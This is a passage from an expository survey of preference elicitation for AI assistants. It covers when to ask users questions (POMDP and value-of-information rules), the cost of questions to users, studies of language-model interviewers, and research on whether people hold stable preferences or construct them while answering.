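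The threshold also says nothing about how much trouble a question is. Boutilier deals with this in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* by treating the interview itself as a decision problem. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function. The assistant can either ask a question q, which has a cost c(q) and may get a wrong answer, or make a final decision, which ends the process. If P is the assistant's current probability distribution over utility functions, the value of its position is the larger of two quantities:

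- Deciding now: the expected utility of the best decision under P
- Asking: the highest value, over all questions q, of −c(q) + γ · Σ Pr(answer | q, P) · V(P after the answer)

The assistant stops asking questions when deciding now is worth at least as much as asking another. It needs no separate threshold for stopping, because the penalty for a question is on the same scale as the quality of the decision.

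The formula also counts the value of later questions, which Chajewska and colleagues leave out because the full calculation is intractable. Leaving it out can stop an assistant from asking anything. For example, with the same two values of k and a noisy user (β = 1), a single answer to "C or B?" never changes the booking. But if the user answers B twice, and errors are independent, the probability that k is 0.05 falls to 0.17 and B becomes the better booking. The two questions together are worth about 0.036 points, so if the penalty is 0.01 points per question, the assistant should ask. An assistant that judges each question separately never starts, because no single comparison between the trips is worth 0.01 points.

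Boutilier gives a more striking example. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring, and a user likes two neighbouring ones, but the assistant doesn't know which two. It can choose a gamble between any two neighbours or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. Gambling on the right pair is worth about 0.95. If the assistant learns that the user likes outcome 6, two pairs are still possible, and a gamble on either is worth about 0.73 on average, still less than the safe option. Another question would identify the pair. The one-question-at-a-time method assigns every question a value of zero, so the assistant chooses the safe outcome. With the POMDP method, it asks questions.

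Planning a whole interview is hard in practice. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, Boutilier's program needed about 3.3 hours of advance computation. It could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second, but its approximations sometimes made it repeat itself or ask nonsensical questions. *Preference Construction* (2025) plans during the interview, using tree search to look several questions ahead from the current answers. However, its search aims to reduce uncertainty about the user's preferences and does not score the quality of the final decision.

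*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) chooses the query expected to reveal the most about which policy is best.

### When the answers are noisy

Some recent methods still assume perfect answers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) does so explicitly, although it describes an older approach by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows for a limited number of wrong answers. Choice models such as the softmax also tolerate mistakes.

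Noise also makes it harder to know when to stop asking questions. Many experiments fix the number, and the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions*, for example, used 10 comparisons per task. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) proposes a stopping rule for choosing the best of several options when the user's judgements contain random errors. The program ranks the options again after every answer, then asks the user to compare the top option with the highest-ranked one it hasn't yet been compared with.

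For each rival, the program calculates the probability that the leader is worse than that rival by more than a set tolerance. It adds up these probabilities and stops asking questions when the total is low enough. The total can only overstate the risk, because it counts some possibilities more than once.

With 15 options, comparing every pair would take 105 judgements. The program starts with 15 comparisons and can ask for up to 30 more. In simulations across several problem sizes, with a tolerance of 5 percent and a risk limit of 10 percent, the stopping rule saved 11 to 36 percent of the additional comparisons. When the rule stopped the questions, the loss exceeded the tolerance in at most 9.5 percent of cases. The guarantee depends on the program's assumptions about how noisy the answers are.

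*VISTA* (2026), a method for adapting language models to a user's values from a few survey answers, uses a simpler rule: it stops asking when the most informative remaining question offers less than a set fraction of the information that the best question offered at the start. This rule is easy to apply, but the fraction doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of loss. If the first question was very informative, the method could stop asking while an important choice is still unresolved.

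Myers and colleagues tested a program with 22 people in a driving simulator. The program asked a question only when the question's expected value exceeded a threshold, and it asked during the drive rather than strictly beforehand. It averaged 8.2 questions, against 10.3 for a program that asked when it was uncertain and 8.8 for one that asked at random. Among participants who cared most about speed, its average speed was 8 percent away from the one they preferred, compared with 15 percent for the uncertainty program and 11 percent for the random one. The researchers had set the thresholds so that all three programs would ask about equally often. The study is therefore evidence that better-chosen questions help, but it doesn't show how few would have been enough.

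### How many questions the full weights take

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that any method needs at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) comparisons to learn d weights to within an error of ε. The argument is similar to the one for the three trips. A smaller ε means more weight vectors to tell apart, and each answer can only divide them into a few groups. For example, singling out one of a million candidates takes at least 20 yes-or-no answers in the worst case, because 19 answers can distinguish only about 524,000.

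This bound is fairly encouraging because halving the error adds only a fixed number of questions, but it applies to weighted sums. If the assistant knows only that improving an objective never makes things worse, the difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this for the task of finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two people, so even acting well is hard in that case.

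*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) gives an upper limit on the number of reward queries in a different setting, where a system explores its environment before asking about rewards. The limit depends on the length of the task, the complexity of the reward class and a problem-specific constant. Apart from logarithmic factors, it doesn't depend on how close to optimal the policy must be. A stricter target requires more exploration, which doesn't take up the user's time.

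Zilberstein and colleagues also tried their method on people. Participants compared pairs of results for the whole US heart-transplant system, each described by six objectives, such as years of life gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. In simulations with six weights, randomly chosen questions failed to reach the required accuracy within 250 comparisons. Their algorithm needed fewer comparisons than a version of minimax regret they had adapted to learn the weights.

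The 26 people who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74). The study excluded people who gave up, on average after 8.3 questions, so the figure of about 40 describes only people willing to continue. Each finisher then answered 10 more comparisons as a check, and the learned weights predicted 80 percent of the answers in which the person expressed a preference. If people had answered without error from fixed weights, the algorithm would have guaranteed weights within 0.05 of the true ones, and predictions should have failed only on close comparisons. Most of the failures were fairly close, since accuracy rose to 93.6 percent when the researchers allowed a margin of 0.1 in utility.

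Forty questions is many more than the two or three that some of the pregnant women needed, but Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights that would remain useful if the available policies changed. A small regret for one set of policies doesn't guarantee a small regret for another. In the day-trip example, a k of 0.09 was harmless until trip C sold out.

For a single decision, much less information might have been enough. The researchers averaged the participants' weights and used them to optimise an allocation policy. On records from 2019, this policy achieved 95 percent of the utility of the best allocation possible with hindsight, while the existing US policy achieved 66 percent. But a policy that always chose the patient with the most years of life to gain achieved 92 percent. Years of life gained had the largest average weight, so knowing which objective mattered most would have achieved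 most of the improvement. Using the full set of weights added three percentage points and raised the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients from 60.8 to 66.2 percent.

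## What does answering cost the user, and when is a question worth asking?

Boutilier's formula for ending an interview subtracts a cost c(q) for every question, but someone has to decide how large that cost is. The examples so far have assumed a number, such as 0.01 points. For a real user, the cost includes the time and mental effort of answering, and the interruption if the question arrives while they are busy. It also includes a delay to the task if the assistant can't continue without the answer. Some users lose patience and stop answering, so the assistant never gets answers to its remaining questions.

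### Measuring the burden

The time users spend answering is the easiest part of the burden to measure, because software can record it. For mental effort, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own success at the task. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of people teaching household robots about personal objects, averages the six ratings into one workload score. Separate items measure the burden of being interrupted, monitoring gaps in the robot's knowledge, and reconstructing the context. The researchers had planned to combine these three items into one score, but the answers agreed too little across items, so they analysed each one separately.

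The delay depends on the user's schedule as much as on the question. A question that takes ten seconds to answer delays the work by ten seconds if the user is at the screen, and by half a day if they are on a flight.

People who give up don't fill in the questionnaire at the end, so a low average workload score may leave out those who found the questions most tiresome. The average number of questions in the heart-transplant study also left out people who quit.

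Another drawback is that people who had answered an assistant's questions spent less time reviewing its response, according to *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

### Why counting questions is not enough

Many evaluations of language-model assistants measure the user's burden by counting or capping questions. A count treats all questions as equal, even if some are unnecessary. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two customer-service agents that each ask one question. One asks the user to confirm which order they mean, although the user has only one. The other proposes a replacement product, which only the user can approve.

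Their alternative is an attention cost, which adds two surcharges to each question q:

attention cost = Σ [1 + (1 − r(q)/20) + (1 − v(q)/10)]

Here r(q) is a score from 0 to 20 for how easy the question is to read and act on. The score v(q), from 0 to 10, is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. A question with r = 16 and v = 8 has a cost of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. The cost can range from 1 to 3 units.

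A language model assigns both scores. On held-out pairs of questions, it agreed with human annotators 90 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. To check the whole formula, two other annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations that had equal numbers of questions but different attention costs. When they saw a difference, they picked the conversation with the higher attention cost as more tiring 75 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Using v(q) alone matched their choices 73.6 percent of the time, and using the number of words in the questions matched only 56.7 percent, so pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones. However, the annotators were only reading transcripts, and someone who has to answer the questions might judge them differently.

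### Limiting the number of questions

Zhang and colleagues used this cost to test what happens when an agent may ask only one, two or three optional questions per task. They ran eight language models in four customer-service domains: retail, airline, telecom and online shopping. Another language model played each customer, starting from a vague request and giving details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 optional questions per session.

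| Question limit | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns differ because the agents earned much of their reward without asking anything. With unlimited questions they averaged 49.4 points out of 100, and only about 14 of those came from asking. Limiting them to one question lowered their average by 7.1 points, which is a small part of the 49.4 but about half of the gain from asking.

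The questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points of reward per unit of the user's attention. The limit therefore benefits users who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention, but leaves more patient users worse off.

Two accounting details affect how much a user would notice. The limit applies to messages, and agents limited to one message asked several questions in 64 percent of their messages, compared with 53 percent without a limit. This made little difference, since counting every question separately still gives a saving of 68 percent. Exchanges that company policy requires, such as identity checks, matter more. They were not counted, although there were more than three per session. If each had counted as one unit, the savings would have been about 38, 27 and 17 percent.

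The number of questions a model asked was also a poor predictor of how much it gained from them. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16 percent.

In an added review step, the agent checks each proposed question against a record of what the user has already said. This cut the cost by another 13 percent at the same limit, with little loss of reward. The review removed 20 percent of the least valuable questions and 5 percent of the most valuable ones. In the shopping tasks, however, it sometimes blocked necessary questions. An agent would see a list of waist sizes on a product page and treat the size as known, although the shopper had never said which one they wanted.

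Asking too little was the larger problem in shopping. Each shopper had about seven unstated requirements, and even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31 percent of them. An attention cost can't measure this, because it covers only the questions the agent asked.

### Deriving the value-of-information rule

A fixed limit treats every task alike. The alternative is to decide question by question, using the value of information from the previous section. If a question costs c, asking it is better than acting now when

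expected outcome after the answer − c > expected outcome now

Rearranging this shows that the assistant should ask only if the expected improvement in the outcome, called the value of information, is greater than c. If the probabilities are right, the improvement can't be negative, because the assistant could always ignore the answer. It is zero when every possible answer would lead to the same action.

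Suppose the day-tripper needs a train ticket that can't be exchanged. The assistant is 90 percent sure they want the morning train. The right ticket is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.3 points.

- Acting now is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points.
- After a perfectly reliable answer, the ticket is always right and worth 10. The improvement is 1 point, so the assistant should ask.
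- If the user misreads the question 5 percent of the time, following the answer gives the right ticket 95 percent of the time. The improvement is 0.5 points, and asking is still worthwhile.
- If the user misreads it 10 percent of the time, following the answer is right 90 percent of the time, which is no better than the assistant's own guess. The question is worth nothing.

Now suppose the assistant is also 90 percent sure that the user wants a window seat, and the right seat is worth 1 point. Even a perfect answer would improve the outcome by only 0.1 points on average, so the assistant should book a window seat without asking. If its rule were "ask whenever you are less than 95 percent sure", it would ask both questions, and with a threshold of 85 percent it would ask neither.

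### Letting a language model estimate the gain

The probabilities are easy to write down for a train ticket. For less clear-cut requests, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate them. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts how the user might answer and how the probabilities would change. It asks the question with the largest expected improvement after subtracting the burden of answering, and acts when no question has a positive net value.

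The researchers tested the rule on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease from patient conversations, recommending a flight and shopping online with incomplete instructions. A correct animal guess was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. With the same cost per question in both tasks, the program kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. Across all tasks, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each task and cost.

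The exceptions are informative. These are the average scores of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the combined animal and disease tasks:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest cost, the best alternative was to ask nothing. If an assistant's probabilities are correct, following the rule can't do worse on average than acting immediately, so the score of −0.96 suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

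Zhang and colleagues had less success with an adapted version of the rule. It didn't reduce the demand on users' attention, and when they combined it with a question limit, it chose less valuable questions than agents that had only the limit. But their version asked whenever an answer would sufficiently reduce the model's uncertainty about what the user meant. It ignored how much the answer would improve the task reward, so it would have asked about the window seat. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this shortcut than against the original rule.

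The designer also still has to choose c. Dong and colleagues use the same c for every question and call this a simplification. With the attention cost from *Ask Less, Ask Better*, c could vary from 1 to 3 units, but the designer would still need to know how many points of outcome one unit is worth to this user.

### When the average user needs no questions

The value-of-information rule averages over what the user might want. If most users want the same thing, the best average result may come from guessing, and the people with unusual tastes pay for it. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a simple model. A user has n yes-or-no preferences. The assistant asks about k of them, guesses the rest and gets B wrong, which gives the user a utility of

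U = n − k − B

Answering a question is therefore as bad for the user as a wrong guess. Users come in two types with opposite tastes, and each user differs from their type on any given preference with probability p.

Suppose that n is 10, p is 0.1 and the types are equally common. Without questions, the assistant gets half the preferences wrong and the user's utility is 5. One answer reveals the user's type fairly reliably, so the assistant gets each of the other nine preferences wrong with probability 0.18, and utility rises to 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38. A second question would lower it to 6.56. If p is 0.4, people hardly resemble their type. Asking one question then gives a utility of 4.68, which is less than the 5 from asking none, so the assistant shouldn't ask.

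Now suppose 90 percent of users belong to one type and p is back at 0.1. If the assistant asks nothing and always guesses the majority's tastes, majority users average 9 points and minority users average 1, for an overall average of 8.2. Asking two questions would raise the minority's average to about 6.0 but lower the majority's to about 7.1. The overall average would fall to 7.0, so an assistant that maximizes it asks nothing.

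Park and colleagues tried the same idea on real data, 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They treated each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess and counted a person's top two kinds as liked. Asking about four kinds gave the highest average utility. When they gave extra weight to the people who did worst, the best number to ask about rose to nine, and with still more weight, to ten.

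More concern for the worst-off doesn't always mean asking more questions. In the two-type model, asking all ten questions leaves everyone with a utility of zero, because the burden of answering cancels the entire benefit. The model also assumes that each question is equally burdensome for every user. Answering may be harder for someone who types slowly or is using a second language. If they also have unusual tastes, neither more questions nor fewer would serve them well.

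### When the user is busy

Both of these models assume the user is available to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers a person who checks in only occasionally and has several agents working for them. The total cost has four components: one for each period a task remains unfinished, one for each search through existing records, one for notifying the person of a question, and one for the person's time in answering it. After asking, an agent can keep working or searching, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself.

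In one of their examples, a period of delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1 point, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available in half of the periods. The records contain the missing information half of the time, and a single search shows whether they do. The best first step depends on whether the agent has anything else to do:

| Other work left | Expected cost of searching first | Expected cost of asking first |
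|---|---|---|
| None | **3.10** | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | **3.55** |

An agent should search if it has nothing else to do, but ask straight away if it has other work, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas a search would hold the work up. The chance that the person has to answer then rises from 50 to 75 percent, but the total cost still falls. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against rating an agent simply by how many questions it asks. An assistant that asks first can save time in the same way, for instance by checking opening hours and train times while it waits for the day-tripper's reply.

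When several agents share one person, an answer to one agent delays the others. In one example, the person should answer agent A before agent B, but should answer B first if a third agent, C, joins the queue. A's task is urgent, but A will probably find its answer in the records, which leaves the person free to help C. A priority score based on each task alone can't get both cases right. The proposed method instead estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task.

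However, their agents never act on a guess, and every answer is correct. We can therefore use the model to work out when to ask and whom to answer first, but not whether a 90 percent guess about the train is good enough.

### Language models as interviewers

All these calculations take the candidate questions as given. Tests with people are needed to find out whether a language model can come up with good questions and whether people find them tiring. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, using an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 interviewed each participant for up to five minutes, then used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases.

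The model had three tasks, which were to predict which online articles a person would want to read, predict when they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and decide which email addresses a website should accept. It asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented borderline cases for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a short description of their preferences instead. For the articles, some participants labelled examples from an existing collection, chosen either at random or for variety by an active-learning method. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and domain.

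Li and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer and how quickly it rose during the interview. Interviews did better than written descriptions in 7 of 10 comparisons by the speed-weighted measure, and in 6 of 10 by the final probability. Yes-or-no questions did better in every domain, though the groups were too small to confirm this for the bread question. For articles, interviews clearly did better than both ways of labelling examples, especially when the questions were open-ended.

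Participants also rated how mentally demanding the process was from 1 to 7, using wording from NASA-TLX. They generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and they found judging cases or answering yes-or-no questions less demanding. Every method had the same five minutes, so the experiment compares what each one achieves in that time but doesn't show whether the interview was worth five minutes.

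In the email task, written descriptions made the predictions slightly worse than having no information at all. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". (Questions that users can't answer accurately are the subject of the next section.)

### Better questions, and a disappointing hour

GATE gave simple instructions to an existing model. *STaR-GATE* (2024) trained a model to ask questions that lead to better responses, and after two rounds of training its responses won 72 percent of comparisons against the original model's. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combined a language model with an explicit probability model of the user's preferences, like those in earlier sections. Given the same questions and answers, the combination predicted people's preferences better than the language model alone, and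 it chose more useful comparisons to ask about.

The users in *STaR-GATE* were language models playing roles. *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains a questioner on conversations generated by GPT-4, warns that real people may behave somewhat differently. Li and colleagues had already found that simulated people resembled real ones in the article and email tasks but not on the ethics of stealing bread. This possible mismatch is also a reason to be cautious about the exact percentages in *Ask Less, Ask Better*.

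*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports the basic idea in a larger test, in which 400 real people designed a feed of posts from the social network Bluesky. Everyone first wrote a plain description. A language model then interviewed some of them, while the others wrote a second description with written guidance on the same points. Of those interviewed, 48 percent preferred the feed based on the interview and 29 percent preferred the one based on their first description. Of those given written guidance, 33 percent preferred the feed based on their second description and 28 percent preferred the one based on their first, a difference that could easily be chance. The interview caused no significant mental burden or frustration, but some people found the resulting feed repetitive because the interview had led them to specify too much.

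Taking more of the user's time doesn't guarantee a better result. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour on ten psychological topics, with follow-up questions adapted to each person. The participants then answered 25 questions about moral and personal dilemmas, and another model tried to predict their choices from the transcript. It scored 40.0 percent, compared with 39.2 percent when it had no information about the person and 40.7 percent for choosing the most common answer. Adapted follow-ups did no better than a fixed set.

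The interview transcripts made the model considerably better at identifying participants' self-reported personality types. But for 85 percent of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues examined, a review found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In GATE, five minutes of questions improved predictions even about the ethics of stealing bread. This is probably because GATE's questions were about the decisions the model had to predict, while the hour-long interviews were about the person in general.

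## Does the user always have a reward function to report?

The user may not have a reward function, although the methods described so far assume that one exists, even if it takes many questions to work out. For most of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues examined, nothing in the hour-long interview explained the person's choice. The interviewer may have asked the wrong questions, but some participants may also have had no view on those dilemmas until they had to choose. Other users know exactly what they want, but no reward function for the task can represent it.

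### Preferences formed while answering

An assistant that elicits a reward function uses questions to measure what the user wants. This assumes that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and that careful questions can bring these out without changing them. *Knowing What You Want*, a 1980 chapter by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, calls this assumption "an article of faith" among researchers. Fischhoff later subtitled *Value Elicitation* (1991) "Is There Anything in There?"

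Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argues that people often construct their preferences while answering. He repeats a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research on preferences best fits the third umpire's view.

Much of his evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people rank the same options differently depending on the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one such experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with two bets:

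- The safe bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. The players also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 percent asked for more money for the long shot. No single reward function fits both answers, because these players ranked the safe bet higher when choosing and the long shot higher when setting prices.

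The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result in 1979. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work and designed their own study to address them, but the reversals persisted. Later research found a similar effect without gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67 percent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

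Reversals don't prove that people have no stored preferences. A person might have one that shows in their choices and that a question about prices distorts. But the reversals don't settle whether the choices or the prices give the true answer, so somebody has to decide.

Slovic applies the idea mainly to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as homes, careers and surgery. People are also most likely to want help with these decisions. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that because mental capacity is limited, consumers often lack well-defined preferences and construct them with whatever strategy suits the task. But according to Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, people build these specific preferences from more basic values. For example, the day-tripper may dislike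 wasting money but have no exchange rate between euros and points of interest until someone asks for one.

This view still allows interviews, but it changes their purpose. Slovic and two colleagues criticised surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect the environment. They recommended splitting the judgement into several dimensions and combining them systematically, much as the weighting methods described earlier do. The survey's designers would then be building "a defensible expression of value" rather than uncovering an existing one. Slovic also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who applied the idea to medicine. If a patient's preferences form while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps shape them, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

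### The case for stable preferences

Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) proposes the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people do have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are. Their first answers in an unfamiliar situation may therefore look irrational, but later ones should become more consistent.

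Some experiments support him. Slovic reports that two research teams eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. However, the participants may have learned that inconsistency was penalized rather than discovered a preference they already had. Someone having a house designed or deciding about a prenatal test also doesn't get dozens of practice rounds.

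Plott, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, also gives a practical defence of the theory that people choose rationally. He concedes that direct tests can reject it, but says economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. This is a good reason to use the theory to predict markets, but a weaker one for an assistant to trust one person's first answer.

Studies in health economics that ask people to value states of health provide a different kind of evidence. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* found little sign that people's preferences developed during elicitation, and earlier studies using other methods had similar results. Preferences did seem to develop for a minority, but this had little effect on the group's average values. That is reassuring for a health service that uses averages, but an assistant with a single user can't tell from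 an average whether that user belongs to the minority.

The disagreement affects what an assistant should do with inconsistent answers. Suppose one method of asking gives k = 0.05 for the day-tripper and another gives 0.12. If the user has a stable k and answers with random errors, more questions will bring the average closer to it. If the user hasn't discovered k yet, a few cheap trips might teach them more than further questions would. But if each method led the user to construct a different k, the average of 0.085 is no more accurate than either answer, because the user had no earlier value for it to match.

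### Features the user has to learn about

Someone buying their first hiking boots can usually state a size and a budget. If they have never heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain a boot can handle safely, they can't say how much of it they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, build a model of such users called CoPref. It borrows a classification from information economics, which sorts features by what a person needs before they can form a preference:

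- For a search feature, such as price, a question is enough.
- For an experience feature, the user needs to see examples. They know what they like when they see it.
- For a credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, the user needs an explanation.

The user's preference state, Sₜ, is the set of features about which they have formed a preference by turn t. The set starts small and grows when the assistant mentions a new feature in a suitable kind of message. Questions work only for search features, while examples and explanations work for other features too. An assistant that only asks questions will therefore never learn what the user would want from those other features.

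Having no preference is also different from being indifferent. If two sweaters are equally good for a user, a one-euro discount on either should make them choose it. A user who doesn't know how the fabrics differ may still hesitate after the discount. If this user picks "About Equal" in a comparison, a choice model will give fabric little weight, even though the user might care a lot about it once they understood the difference.

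Saracay and colleagues tested their classification with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as the neckline or the material, participants could answer a question, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, although 28 percent had described themselves as very familiar with sweaters. Participants stated a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples and 75 percent of the time after asking for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone, so a designer can't decide in advance which features need only a question.

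The study is small, and a request for examples doesn't prove that someone had no preference, since people may also ask out of curiosity. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, but writing down a preference doesn't show that the person would stick to it.

### A test with simulated shoppers

CoShop is a benchmark in which language models serve simulated CoPref users looking for clothes, films or books. The model has up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask 20 questions and show 10 items. It then searches the catalogue alone and recommends five items. The user picks one of them, judging only by the preferences they have formed by then. The pick counts as correct if it is the item a real customer had bought or rated highly.

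| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | **56%** | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | **46%** | **20%** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The low scores come from the difficulty of learning the user's preferences, not from poor searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3 percent on average when it had the user's full preferences from the start, but 27.6 percent when it had to learn them through conversation. Part of this drop would occur with any user who starts with a vague request. To separate that part from the effect of users not having answers ready, Saracay and colleagues also tested users who could answer every question. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0 percent with these users and 27.7 percent with CoPref users, so about half of its successes with the users who could answer everything depended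 on their having an answer ready.

No model got users to form more than 54 percent of their preferences. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they almost never explained anything. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. When the models showed an item, they tended to describe the features the user already knew about. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's average rose from 36 to 46 percent.

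Users also need preferences to judge the result. GPT-5.2 included the right item in its five recommendations for 65 percent of the clothes shoppers, but only 56 percent picked it. Some of these failures came from incomplete descriptions in the final report. For most models, the larger cause was that users hadn't formed the preferences they needed to distinguish the right item from the other four.

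The exact percentages depend heavily on how the simulation sorts features, which is based on each user's past purchases. If a person buys items with some feature much more often than chance, the feature counts as one they can state. By this rule, a book's author was a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, although many real readers can name an author they like. The 27.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how these models would do with real customers. The comparison for GPT-5.2 is more informative because it shows what happens when asking questions is not enough, regardless of how often that occurs in practice.

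Despite its name, CoPref is also closer to Plott's view than to Slovic's. Each user has a target item from the beginning, and its features determine every preference the user forms. The assistant affects when the user becomes aware of a preference, but not what it is. If preferences depended on which examples the user saw first, there would be no correct item to score against.

### Preferences that a question can't reach

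Another benchmark, *ACCORD* (2026), includes what it calls triggered preferences, which the user forms only when the assistant mentions a relevant fact. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates might want them after the assistant describes a shoe that has them. In the simulation, the assistant can bring out such a preference only by mentioning the specific feature, not by asking general questions. *ACCORD* compares triggered preferences with firm preferences that the user has but didn't mention, flexible ones, and unachievable ones, for which the user has to accept a fallback.

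The strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received these average scores, where 1 means that it fully satisfied the preference:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable, with a fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | **0.23** | 0.65 |

Triggered preferences were by far the hardest kind in shopping. In travel, three of the five models did slightly worse on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones. No model satisfied all of a user's preferences in more than 30 percent of the scenarios in either domain.

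The researchers also told the models to consider, before every step, whether they were unsure what the user wanted. This did not consistently improve results, and two of the weaker models asked so many questions that they often ran out of turns. The instruction can help a model notice an unanswered question, but here the user has no answer until the model mentions the right fact. The value-of-information rule has the same limitation, because it assigns no value to a remark that would lead the user to form a new preference.

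The designers made it a rule that triggered preferences can't come up in reply to a general question. They also set the share of these preferences at 7 percent of all preferences in shopping and 16 percent in travel. The scores therefore measure how well models cope with triggered preferences, not how common they are.

### How an interview changed its participants

The social media study by Popowski and colleagues, which had real users, suggests that both views of preference are partly right. Some participants had left things out. One asked for game updates and scores, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which sports they meant, they named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. This person clearly had a preference already and needed only a specific question. Popowski and colleagues call the general problem an articulation gap, meaning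 that people want a custom feed but don't foresee the decisions that go into one. Written advice alone had brought no clear improvement, so knowing what to consider was apparently not enough.

The interview also seems to have changed how people judged the results. Everyone rated posts from two feeds, one based on their first description and one based on the interview or the written advice. For posts from the first feed, the odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as high among people who had received only written advice as among people who had been interviewed. The researchers assigned participants at random, so the interview probably caused the difference. They suspect that people became more exacting because they had to spell out their wishes. Some of the effect may also come from seeing the first feed next to a better one. Either way, an assistant can't assume that users will judge its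 work by the standards they had before the questions started.

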